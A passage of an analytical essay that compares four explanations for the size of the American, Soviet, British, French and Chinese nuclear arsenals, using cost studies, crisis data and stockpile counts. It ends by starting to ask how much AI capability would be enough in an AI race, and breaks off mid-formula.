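Submarines were easier to hunt in the 1960s than their reputation suggests. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum McNamara sent to President Johnson in December 1964, says that almost all Soviet missile submarines carried missiles with a range of 350 nautical miles and had to surface to fire them. These boats had to come close to the American coast, where the United States could listen for them. Quieter submarines and longer-range missiles made the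 search harder. Pentagon analysts calculated that raising the missiles' range from 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles would add about 25 percent to the cost of an equally effective defence. Later Soviet missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters.

A mobile missile on land has no silo to protect it, so an attacker who knows roughly where it is can destroy it with a near miss, but finding it is hard. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force's official survey found no conclusive proof that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The United States had watched Soviet launchers for years and may have been better prepared to find them, but it never had to do so in a war.

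In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985, republished 2026), Leitenberg judged that the United States had a great advantage until the mid-1970s, then lost most of it as the Soviet Union added warheads and hardened its silos. A missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail against one built for 2,000. Nobody had ever launched hundreds of missiles at once in a war, and nobody knew whether the other side would fire its own before they landed. Leitenberg may have underrated American capabilities, because he wrote before researchers could study the secret intelligence programs that Long and Green describe. But those programs could not remove the uncertainty about how a first strike would go.

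The number of Soviet weapons that would survive an attack depended as much on the size of the Soviet force as on the skill of the attacker. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as saying that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had about 2,000. By 1973, Kissinger said, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of the Soviet force would have left six or seven weapons in 1962 and about 160 in 1973.

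An attacker would have to destroy 99.4 percent of those 1,600 missiles to leave no more than ten. If each warhead independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, three per missile leave about 13 survivors and four leave about 3, so the attacker needs four per missile, or 6,400 warheads. Kissinger put American strategic weapons that year at 7,000 to 8,000. Counterforce can therefore explain a strategic arsenal of several thousand weapons, which deterrence can't. But the calculation leaves out Soviet submarines and bombers and assumes the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

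### Protecting allies

Extended deterrence means using one's own weapons to deter attacks on allies. The Soviet Union could easily believe that the United States would retaliate for the destruction of New York. It had more reason to doubt that an American president would destroy Moscow over an invasion of West Germany, because doing so would risk Soviet retaliation against American cities that were still intact.

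*Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capabilities in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963), a RAND report for the Air Force, argued that a second strike was enough to deter an attack on the United States, but that deterring lesser attacks depended on Soviet fear that the United States would start a nuclear war. That fear would fade as the likely damage to America grew. The threat to strike first would be easier to believe if the United States could destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and had defences against the rest. This would require enough weapons to attack Soviet missiles as well as Soviet cities.

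Besides damage limitation, the United States relied on troops and battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe to protect its allies. Their presence meant that a war there might turn nuclear under the pressure of events, even if no president would deliberately sacrifice American cities. This is the best argument for some of the thousands of short-range weapons, but it depends on making an unintended nuclear war more likely. Stronger conventional forces would have avoided that danger, and Wohlstetter and Rowen thought the United States and its allies could afford them. They doubted that nuclear weapons were an adequate response to every kind of limited aggression. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, asked what happens to deterrence when carrying out the threat would kill too many people to be acceptable.

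The Soviet Union did not invade western Europe while the United States had a large lead, or after most of that lead had gone. This suggests that the lead was not essential, but it's weak evidence, because Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade. Hoffman and colleagues admitted that the United States might have handled earlier crises without superiority, but wrote that they knew of no evidence to prove it. They did not prove that superiority had been necessary either, but their case for caution was reasonable, because a country that gave up its lead could not quickly get it back.

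### Superiority in a crisis

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) explains how a larger arsenal could help even if both sides would suffer terribly in a war. In a nuclear crisis, each side can take steps that raise the risk of war, and the side that is willing to run the greater risk gets its way. Suppose a state gains V if its rival backs down and loses L if there is a war. The highest risk it will accept is

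```
V / (V + L)
```

If V is 10 and L is 90, the state will accept a 10 percent risk. If more weapons would let it destroy enough of the enemy's force to reduce L to 40, it will accept 20 percent, and a rival that still expects to lose 90 will give way first. But if the rival valued the prize at 22.5 instead of 10, a little more than twice as much, it would also accept a 20 percent risk, which would cancel the state's very large military advantage.

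Kroenig tested whether having the larger arsenal helped states win crises against other nuclear-armed states. He split each crisis into pairs of opponents and recorded how each state fared, which gave 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal won 14 of 26 times (54 percent), compared with 4 of 26 (15 percent) for states with the smaller arsenal. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional strength, whether a state could launch a second strike, and how near the crisis was to its territory.

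The 52 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each pair of states appears twice and several pairs come from the same crisis. If no pair had two winners, the state with the larger arsenal won 14 of the 18 decided cases. By chance alone, it would win at least 14 about 1.5 percent of the time. If three of those wins had gone to the other side, the split would be 11 to 7, and chance alone would produce at least 11 wins about a quarter of the time. The finding therefore depends on a few judgments about who won. The United States also often had the larger arsenal, and its other advantages are hard to control for completely.

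Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to do something, and found that threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to work than threats from other states. They later concluded, in words quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, that nuclear weapons had given states "precious little coercive leverage". Both results can be right, because the victories Kroenig counted include cases in which a state defended what it already had, and superiority may help a state do that even if it doesn't help it take anything from an opponent.

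The Cuban missile crisis supports Kroenig's case better than any other single example. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles when, by Kissinger's count, it was behind by about 30 to 1. But the United States also had stronger forces around Cuba, and President Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1982 six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor. By then they were campaigning to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, so they had a reason to remember it that way. Soviet leaders seem to have drawn the opposite lesson, since they resolved never to be so far behind again.

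### Numbers as political signals

A government may also have good reason to match a rival's arsenal when others think the numbers matter, even if its own leaders privately do not. In the 1970s American officials asked for "essential equivalence", meaning forces that neither allies nor the Soviet Union would see as inferior. They worried that a visible Soviet lead would frighten allies into concessions, or tempt Moscow to push harder, even if the lead had no military value.

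Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator and adviser to several presidents, made a related argument about military outcomes. It depends on what the weapons could do, whereas an argument from appearances needs only a belief about them. As Leitenberg summarises it, Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. An American president would then hold back, fearing that the remaining Soviet weapons would destroy American cities. Soviet leaders could exploit this in a crisis without firing anything, because both sides would know how a war would go. Bundy and others replied that the attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could count on a president to hold back after it.

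The argument that extra weapons impressed rivals and allies explains bombers and long-range missiles better than it explains warheads. They could count missile silos, but the size of the warhead stockpile was secret, so enlarging it would not have impressed them. Allies knew there were short-range weapons in Europe, but they could not see whether there were 5,000 or 7,000.

Competition over appearances also has no limit. If people judge strength by who has more, each side can gain by adding weapons, however many both already have. But a government can change how others interpret the numbers. Officials who kept warning that the United States was falling behind made any Soviet lead more politically useful, while a president who explained convincingly why the lead didn't matter could have reduced its effect. Kissinger asked in 1974 what anyone could do with strategic superiority when both sides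 had so many weapons. Khrushchev's false claims about his missiles showed that a government could appear strong without having the weapons, and that doing so could provoke a rival into building more.

### What a dollar of defence bought

Damage limitation is easier to test than political influence, because analysts can estimate what it costs and how many people it saves. Two Pentagon studies from 1964 made such estimates for a war around 1970. *Damage Limiting* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1964), finished that January, considered fallout shelters, defences against missiles and bombers, and American missiles that would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. Its analysts looked for the cheapest combination that would keep a given share of Americans alive, then compared its cost with what the Soviet Union would have to spend on the attack.

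The answer depended heavily on how the Soviet Union arranged its missiles. If it put three close enough to share an aim point, one American warhead could destroy all three. The table shows how much the United States had to spend for each dollar the Soviet Union spent, when Soviet spending was $15 billion.

| Americans surviving | Total, three missiles per aim point | Total, one per aim point | To offset the next Soviet dollar, three per aim point | To offset the next Soviet dollar, one per aim point |
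|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 percent | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 62 percent | $0.90 | $1.60 | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| 69 percent | $1.90 | $2.60 | $0.90 | $2.00 |
| 75 percent | $3.30 | $4.30 | $0.90 | $3.00 |

The Soviet Union could offset an additional dollar of American defence for 33 cents if its missiles were spread out, but would have to spend $1.11 if they were bunched together, assuming the United States aimed to keep 75 percent of its population alive. Without American missiles to attack the Soviet ones, the comparison was far worse for the United States. Keeping about 82 percent of Americans alive with shelters and defences alone would cost $500 million for each additional Soviet missile, while a reliable Soviet missile cost about $25 million.

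The cheapest way to save lives was to build fallout shelters. Against 400 reliable missiles aimed at cities, a $5.8 billion shelter program would have raised the share of survivors from 30 to 52 percent. Spending another $30 billion, mostly on missile defences, would have raised it only to 66 percent. The United States never built nationwide shelters, which suggests that saving lives was not the main reason it bought so many weapons.

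The second study, in September, was more favourable to defence. It added anti-submarine warfare and used new estimates from the armed services. It found that if the United States attacked first, and had spent as much on limiting damage as the Soviet Union spent on inflicting it, 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive the Soviet second strike, but 53 to 63 million would still die. A damage-limiting force was most valuable to a president who was prepared to start the war. In one example, with the United States spending $54.5 billion, 80 percent of Americans would survive if the Soviet Union struck second, but only 56 percent if it struck first.

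Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, had spent about a year analysing damage limitation for the Pentagon's research director. According to *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), the main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any investment in damage limitation by spending less. Kent credits this conclusion with shifting American policy towards a secure second strike. The table doesn't quite support "any", because modest levels of protection sometimes cost less than the attack needed to overwhelm them.

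McNamara drew a more limited conclusion in his December memorandum. He told Johnson that the Soviet Union could keep the United States from assuring the survival of more than about 80 percent of its people, and could do so for much less than the United States would have to spend. He also listed conditions outside American control. American missiles would limit damage best if the Soviet Union waited an hour or more before attacking cities, and bombers would do so only if it waited eight hours or more.

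McNamara wrote that once the government had enough weapons for assured destruction, it could justify more only by the damage they would prevent. That test set no clear limit on how many to build. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told Johnson that McNamara's own analysis cast doubt on the need for more than 950 Minuteman missiles (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). A White House aide thought there was "a case of sorts" for more than 1,200 if one judged missiles by the lives they might save (*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*). Both men could be right, because the usefulness of the extra missiles depended on their purpose.

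### A reasonable bet that could fail

A government can have good reasons to try damage limitation even if the attempt will probably fail. The cost figures show how the Soviet Union could respond, but American planners had to guess how it would. Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that predictions based on simple assumptions about sensible Soviet behaviour had often been wrong. The Soviet Union might respond slowly, spend its money on something else or build vulnerable missiles. In early 1964, for example, many of its protected missiles were still in groups of three.

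That opportunity did not last. The planners had been right that the Soviet Union was making a mistake, but they could not assume that it would continue to do so. By December 1964 McNamara expected the next large Soviet missile, the SS-9, to have one launcher per site, which was one of the changes that the January study had said would make damage limitation more expensive for the United States.

Whether such a bet is worthwhile also depends on how it affects the chance of war. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans. A new program would save 30 million of them if the rival didn't respond, and nobody if it did. There is a 20 percent chance that the rival wouldn't respond, so on average the program would reduce deaths in a war to 94 million. Expected deaths, including the chance that there is no war, would fall from 5 million to 4.7 million. But if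 the program made the rival more afraid of a first strike, and this raised the chance of war to just over 5.3 percent, expected deaths would return to 5 million.

Another defence of the strategy is that it made the Soviet Union spend money. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one, so each dollar it spent in response was a heavier burden. The Pentagon analysts warned that their ratios did not measure this strain. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was spending about six times as large a share of its output on offensive strategic weapons as the United States was. If American officials wanted to exhaust their rival, even an unsuccessful attempt at damage limitation could have served their purpose. But the Soviet Union spent much of that money on weapons that could kill more Americans, and there is little evidence that American officials intended most of their build-up to exhaust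 it.

### What would settle the dispute

Better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed would help most in judging whether the extra weapons were useful. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes a finding that American counterforce left Soviet leaders "uncertain they could indefinitely maintain a secure second strike". This counts against the claim that retaliation was easy to secure. But a leader can worry about the next decade while being confident that 200 warheads would get through today. Records of how many weapons the Soviet General Staff expected to survive an American attack, year by year, would show whether Soviet leaders doubted their current ability to retaliate or only their future ability. If the number fell to a few dozen in the 1970s or 1980s, the American programs had achieved something very hard to do according to the theory of the nuclear revolution. If it stayed in the hundreds,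 Soviet leaders were worried about losing an ability they still had.

Historians would also need to show that a nuclear advantage changed what a government did. The best evidence would be a record of a leader who gave way in a crisis and told colleagues at the time that the other side's larger arsenal was the reason, especially if the stakes and the conventional forces had favoured standing firm. Most of the recent archival work, including the 2025 history *Negotiating Primacy*, is about what American officials wanted, and their wanting superiority doesn't show that it had this effect. The work shows convincingly that many of them never accepted mutual vulnerability, but the evidence that they could have escaped it is much weaker.

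## States that stopped small and states that cut

All four explanations predict that the United States and the Soviet Union would build large arsenals. Their predictions differ more for the countries that stopped at a few hundred weapons and for the years when the large arsenals shrank. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the main cause.

| Explanation | Who builds most | When growth stops | What causes cuts |
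|---|---|---|---|
| Target lists | States that aim at an enemy's forces rather than its cities | When the list stops growing and every target has enough weapons | A shorter list, a lower damage requirement or more accurate weapons |
| Institutional interests | States where the armed forces and arms makers have the most influence | When leaders or budgets refuse further requests | A leader who overrules them, or a better use for their money |
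| Mutual fear | States with the most dangerous and least predictable rivals | When retaliation is secure or the rival stops | A weaker or friendlier rival, or limits that both sides can check |
| Useful extra weapons | States with allies to protect or a real chance of limiting damage | When more weapons no longer help with either | The loss of the mission, or a better way to carry it out |

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear states' military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, still differed widely in size in January 2026.

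| State | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

The head of US Strategic Command put the Russian total slightly higher in March 2026, at about 4,600. A small arsenal may be an early stage of a large one. North Korea says it wants to expand "exponentially" and probably has enough material for at least 90 warheads. Britain, France and China are better tests because they had decades to build more.

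### Britain and France

During the Cold War, British planners required their nuclear force to be able to destroy Moscow, a standard that became known as the Moscow criterion. When the Soviet Union put interceptors around the city, the US Navy bought the Poseidon missile, which carried a nominal ten warheads. Britain faced the same defences but kept its older Polaris missiles. A secret program called Chevaline gave them decoys and hardened warheads, and reduced the number of warheads on each upgraded missile from three to two.

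Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times. In 2010 the government announced a limit of 40 warheads for that submarine. If each has a yield of about 100 kilotons, a common outside estimate, they amount to 40 × 0.1^(2/3), or 8.6 equivalent megatons. Britain has since stopped publishing these figures, so the load may now be larger, but it would have to grow more than twentyfold to meet McNamara's standard of about 200 equivalent megatons.

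A navy needs about four submarines to be sure of having one on patrol, because the others may be in repair, in training or on their way home. That number doesn't depend on how many targets Russia has, so once Britain had four, the policy gave it no reason to order a fifth.

French governments describe their arsenal as one of "strict sufficiency", reasoning that France only has to threaten more damage than an attacker could gain by defeating it. An attacker who expects damage D with probability q, and would gain G from winning, should hold back if q × D is greater than G. If France were worth a quarter as much to a conqueror as the United States, a quarter of the expected damage would deter an attack. This can justify a somewhat smaller force, but it can't explain why the American stockpile peaked at nearly 60 times the French peak of roughly 540 warheads in the early 1990s.

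Money also limited Britain and France, whose economies were much smaller than that of the United States. Britain saves money by drawing its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. But the American economy was several times larger than either of theirs, not 60 times larger. Money also explains the number of submarines better than the number of warheads, because adding a warhead to a missile costs far less than building another submarine.

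Britain and France could also stop early because the United States was protecting them. American weapons already targeted Soviet airfields, missile silos and armies, so the two countries could build only enough to threaten a few cities. If this was the main reason they stopped, doubts about American protection should lead them to build more.

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a doctrine called "forward deterrence", according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026) reports that France will cooperate with eight European countries, as NATO allies worry about Washington's commitment to Europe. These plans fit the claim that additional weapons help protect allies, but Russia's war in Ukraine gave France another reason to want more weapons.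 The size of the increase will be hard to judge because Macron said France would stop publishing figures about its arsenal, as European Pravda's *Macron* (2026) reports.

American unreliability can't be the only reason small arsenals have begun to grow. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, well before the concerns about the second Trump administration that Kristensen and Korda describe.

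### China before the expansion

China had no nuclear-armed protector after it split with the Soviet Union around 1960, and for years both superpowers were its enemies. Yet in 2020, 56 years after China's first nuclear test, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 200s", which suggests that fear of a powerful rival is not enough to produce a large arsenal. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, is alarmed by China's recent build-up but accepts that for several decades its forces looked consistent with a purely defensive strategy.

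Poverty explains China's small nuclear arsenal only in the early part of this period. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) notes that the arsenal stayed small after the early 1980s, when China had more money and technical skill, and attributes this mainly to its leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons. They wanted assured retaliation, meaning the fewest weapons that could threaten an opponent with a credible second strike, whereas McNamara wanted to guarantee a set level of destruction. In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), Jeffrey Lewis similarly argued that Chinese leaders thought the size and readiness of a nuclear force had little effect on whether it deterred an opponent.

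China supports this account because it long left available technology and material unused. Kristensen and Korda say that it could have put several warheads on each missile from the early 1980s, but it didn't do so until 2014. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2023 China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons, potentially enough for about 1,000 warheads. The Pentagon says China had made no large quantities of plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s. So for about 30 years, China could probably have built several times as many warheads as it did without making more plutonium.

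China was satisfied with a nuclear force that was extremely small by American standards. Until the late 2000s, the DF-5 was the only Chinese missile that could reach the continental United States, and China had about 18 silos for it. If an attack destroyed nine tenths of these missiles, 80 percent of the survivors worked, and 80 percent of those got through, about one warhead would arrive on average (18 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8). China was relying on an American president being unwilling to risk even one warhead, or unsure that the attack would go so well.

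Control of the armed forces may also have kept China's arsenal small. Fravel and Medeiros mention organisational and political constraints that slowed the development of Chinese nuclear doctrine. China kept its warheads under central control, apart from its missiles, so the officers who operated the missiles did not have custody of a growing stockpile. If the armed forces had little say in nuclear policy, the institutional explanation also predicts a small arsenal. It is therefore hard to tell from the Chinese case whether the arsenal stayed small because leaders wanted few weapons or because generals lacked the power to demand more.

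American analysts kept expecting China to behave more like a superpower. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. By contrast, Wohlstetter found that forecasts of Soviet missiles were usually too low.

### The American and Soviet reductions

The United States reduced its own stockpile while the Soviet Union was still building. The figures below are the U.S. Department of Energy's official counts at the end of each fiscal year.

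| Year | US warheads | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 | |
| 1970 | 26,008 | |
| 1974 | 28,537 | SALT I; many missiles receive several warheads |
| 1990 | 21,392 | Treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles |
| 1994 | 10,979 | Withdrawal of short-range weapons; collapse of the Soviet Union |
| 2003 | 10,027 | START I in force |
| 2007 | 5,709 | President George W. Bush orders the stockpile cut by nearly half |
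| 2023 | 3,748 | New START |

Between 1967 and 1990 the American nuclear stockpile shrank by almost a third, although the Soviet stockpile was growing for most of that time. A theory in which each side simply matches the other predicts the reverse. The United States was retiring short-range and defensive weapons, not those that could reach the Soviet Union from America or from submarines. By Kissinger's count, American strategic weapons more than tripled between 1962 and 1973. The United States had built many of the retired weapons to shoot down bombers, and they became much less useful once missiles were the main Soviet threat, so retiring them fits the usefulness explanation.

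Better accuracy is another possible cause of the cuts. If a weapon's chance of destroying its target rises from 50 to 80 percent, planners who want 90 percent confidence need two weapons per target instead of four. But American strategic warheads grew in number during the 1970s, while accuracy was improving, so planners did not use the improvement to shrink the force, though it did let them use smaller warheads. Accuracy probably did more to reduce the short-range arsenal, where precise conventional weapons could take over some nuclear tasks.

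Treaties had a limited direct effect on warhead totals. SALT I limited missile launchers in 1972, but the American stockpile grew by about 2,000 over the next two years. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole category of American and Soviet missiles, and START I, signed in 1991, required significant cuts in strategic arms. But START I did not enter into force until December 1994, by which time the American stockpile had already halved in four years. Neither treaty required the two countries to dismantle the warheads they took off their missiles.

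The fastest reductions followed unilateral announcements. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708 over the following year. The US Army, which had asked for 151,000 nuclear weapons in the 1950s, gave up its last ones. No inspectors checked whether either side kept its promises. Treaties may have helped indirectly, because American and Soviet officials had spent three years inspecting each other's missile bases and the two countries had just agreed on strategic limits.

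The end of the rivalry best explains why both governments were willing to take this risk. Richardson's equations similarly predict that a race between two identical countries settles at a level proportional to the grievance between them, so removing nine tenths of the grievance removes nine tenths of the weapons.

The American stockpile stayed near 10,000 warheads for nine years after 1994, although the Soviet Union no longer existed. According to Brookings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a ceiling of 2,500 in 1995. A cautious government might have kept some warheads in case Russia became hostile again, but 10,000 was a very large reserve against a much poorer country. The delay suggests that existing target lists and the organisations responsible for them kept weapons in the stockpile after the original reason for them had weakened. The president then cut the stockpile almost in half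 by 2007 without a treaty requiring it, which shows that these organisations could slow a reduction but not prevent one.

The cause of the Soviet and Russian cuts is harder to identify. The stockpile fell from more than 40,000 warheads in 1986 to about 4,400 in Russia today. The rivalry ended, the economy collapsed and the arms ministries lost their power within a few years of each other, and any one of these could have caused a large reduction.

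### Why China began to build

China has roughly tripled its nuclear stockpile since 2020. It has been building about 350 missile silos, 320 of them in three desert fields and the rest for newer versions of the DF-5. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, though not all of them have missiles.

The eventual size of China's arsenal is uncertain. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose only from 600 to 620 during 2025. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take 76 new warheads a year. The Pentagon says production has slowed, and its recent reports omit an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

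Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's current warhead count to the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also think China would need more plutonium or enriched uranium to go far beyond 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new civilian reactors could supply over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That would be enough for about 110 warheads a year at about 3 kilograms each, which is roughly the amount implied by the estimate of China's existing stocks. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and some experts consider reactors of this type a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons.

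The Chinese government could have kept its old standard of retaliation and still decided it needed many more missiles. The table applies Lieber and Press's estimates for American submarine-launched warheads (9 percent in 1985, 80 percent in 2017) to an attack that uses two warheads against each Chinese silo.

| Chinese silos | Chance each warhead succeeds | American warheads used | Silos surviving |
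|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 percent | 36 | 15 |
| 18 | 80 percent | 36 | fewer than 1 |
| 368 | 80 percent | 736 | 15 |

China would need 20 times as many silos to have the same 15 missiles left. Missile defences would raise that number further. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors when China began the silo fields in 2020. If each surviving missile carried one warhead and the United States fired four interceptors at each, it could engage 11 of the 15. The American government says the system is not meant for Chinese missiles, but a Chinese planner has no guarantee of that.

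Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American advances could create strong pressure on China to expand its arsenal. But a Belfer Center policy brief on the same subject, *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, predicted only a modest expansion and described a dramatic one as unlikely. If concern about retaliation explains China's buildup, these researchers identified the cause but underestimated its effect.

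China didn't have to respond with silos, however. It also has missiles on trucks and submarines, and Kristensen and colleagues think its launchers in mountain tunnels already make it impossible for any attacker to prevent all retaliation. That might have been enough by the standard that satisfied Chinese leaders for decades. Some American officials therefore believe China has abandoned minimum deterrence and wants to equal or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will produce parity. Analysts also don't think China has put several warheads on each missile in the new silo fields, as it probably would if it wanted to overtake the United States quickly or strike first with as many warheads as possible.

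Kristensen and colleagues think China built up its arsenal to protect its ability to retaliate, but also to respond faster in a crisis, keep up with improvements in American, Russian and Indian forces, and gain the status of a world-class military power. A change in leadership could have made status more important. If earlier leaders' beliefs kept the arsenal small, Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, may believe something different. But the main evidence for his beliefs is the build-up, so using them to explain it is close to circular.

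Some evidence also points to institutional interests. American intelligence reported that corruption had left some of the new silos with lids that didn't work properly. This suggests that people profited from the program, but not that they caused it.

China says it still keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and will never use nuclear weapons first. It has never said what the minimum is. A doctrine without a number can't limit an arsenal, because a government can call 200 or 1,000 warheads the minimum depending on how dangerous it thinks its rivals are.

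### The end of American and Russian limits

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left both countries without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept, because he wanted a treaty that included China.

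The United States argues that extending a limit on two countries makes less sense when a third is expanding its arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, as also complaining that the treaty did not cover Russia's tactical weapons. Russia replied that a broader treaty should include Britain and France. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Each objection is reasonable, and together they leave all five arsenals without limits.

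Little has happened since. In late September the Kremlin said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

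What the United States and Russia do in the next few years will show how much the treaty restrained them. Each has about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 of them on strategic missiles or at bomber bases, by the estimates Fox News cites. The deployed number can exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Both countries could therefore put more warheads on existing missiles without producing any. If they do so soon, the treaty was probably an important restraint; otherwise, they may already have had about as many deployed warheads as they wanted. After Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, both said they were still observing the limits, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

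Governments will have less information for these decisions. Kristensen and Korda note that the end of New START removed the official declarations that outside analysts used. Intelligence agencies still have satellites, but without inspections they have more trouble counting the warheads inside a missile, and that uncertainty encourages governments to plan for the worst case.

### Which predictions held

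The target-list explanation best predicts which countries built the most warheads. The two countries that planned to destroy each other's forces built tens of thousands, while Britain, France and China, which mainly threatened cities, built hundreds. It doesn't explain why governments chose those targets. One answer, from the usefulness explanation, is that the superpowers had more allies to protect and, at least in the American case, some hope of limiting damage. But the United States still had more than 21,000 warheads in 1990, 25 years after McNamara concluded that the Soviet Union could cheaply offset further attempts to limit damage.

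Fear of falling behind is a poor explanation for these cases. China faced two superpowers and built about 200 warheads, and the American stockpile shrank while the Soviet one grew. Fear of being unable to retaliate fits better, because China could be content with a small force until it began to doubt that enough missiles would survive. But almost any arsenal can be made to fit this explanation if nobody outside the government knows how many surviving missiles its leaders consider enough.

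Institutional interests alone can't explain large arsenals, since Britain and France also have armed services and weapons laboratories but kept their arsenals small. The influence of these institutions is clearer in the nine years after 1994, when the American stockpile hardly fell. A yearly count of American targets would help separate the influence of the services and laboratories from that of the planners. If the target list shrank years before the stockpile did, something other than targets was keeping the weapons in service.

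The most important missing evidence is in Moscow and Beijing. Hines had almost no Soviet documents to check his interviews against, and the interviews are mostly about missiles. Production orders for warheads and the military requirements behind them would show whether factories made more than the forces had asked for.

For China, historians would need the records of the decision to build the silo fields. The most important would show how many missiles Chinese leaders expected to survive an American attack, and how many they thought they needed, before and after they decided to expand. Technical information can also change assessments of China's arsenal. NIPP argues that a recent book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who says he had unique access to Chinese weapons information, shows that American analysts had considerably underestimated Chinese warhead technology.

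## What would be enough in advanced AI

McNamara's analysts could calculate what 200 warheads would destroy. Nobody has a comparable figure for artificial intelligence, partly because AI has many uses and a system can be good at one and poor at another. The value of an AI system may also depend on what rivals have. Software that protects a network this year may be useless next year, when attackers have better tools. Judging whether an AI race would overshoot therefore requires first defining the need it would exceed.

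### Three yardsticks

A government wants enough AI to avoid coercion by a rival. Suppose the United States had much better AI than China and demanded that Beijing accept Taiwan's independence. China could refuse if it was confident that its nuclear missiles would survive an attack. To be confident, it would need AI good enough to help protect the missiles and the networks that control them, but that AI might be much less capable than the best American systems.

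A society also needs AI capable enough to study dangerous systems and defend against them. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find software flaws that attackers could exploit. A company that runs a power grid needs a system that can find the same flaws first, so it can fix them. Defenders need better AI as dangerous systems improve, but only enough to keep up with the attackers they face.

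Finally, people want AI for particular purposes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers develop drugs. A biologist has enough once the predictions are as accurate as laboratory measurements, and doesn't need AlphaFold to write emails or run a company. Other goals, such as curing every disease, have no obvious limit.

A country could have all the AI its biologists want and still have too little to protect its submarines. The main dispute is about coercion, because there may be no fixed amount of AI that would be enough to prevent it.

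### The case that only a lead counts

The usual argument that AI has no saturation point is that a lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how a small lead in AI could widen. One country's AI systems learn to do AI research, so better systems produce still better ones. The country then interferes with its rivals' projects and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. By then, even AI far better than today's may not be enough to protect a rival.

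Whether a lead widens depends on how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Suppose a project with capability C improves each month by

```
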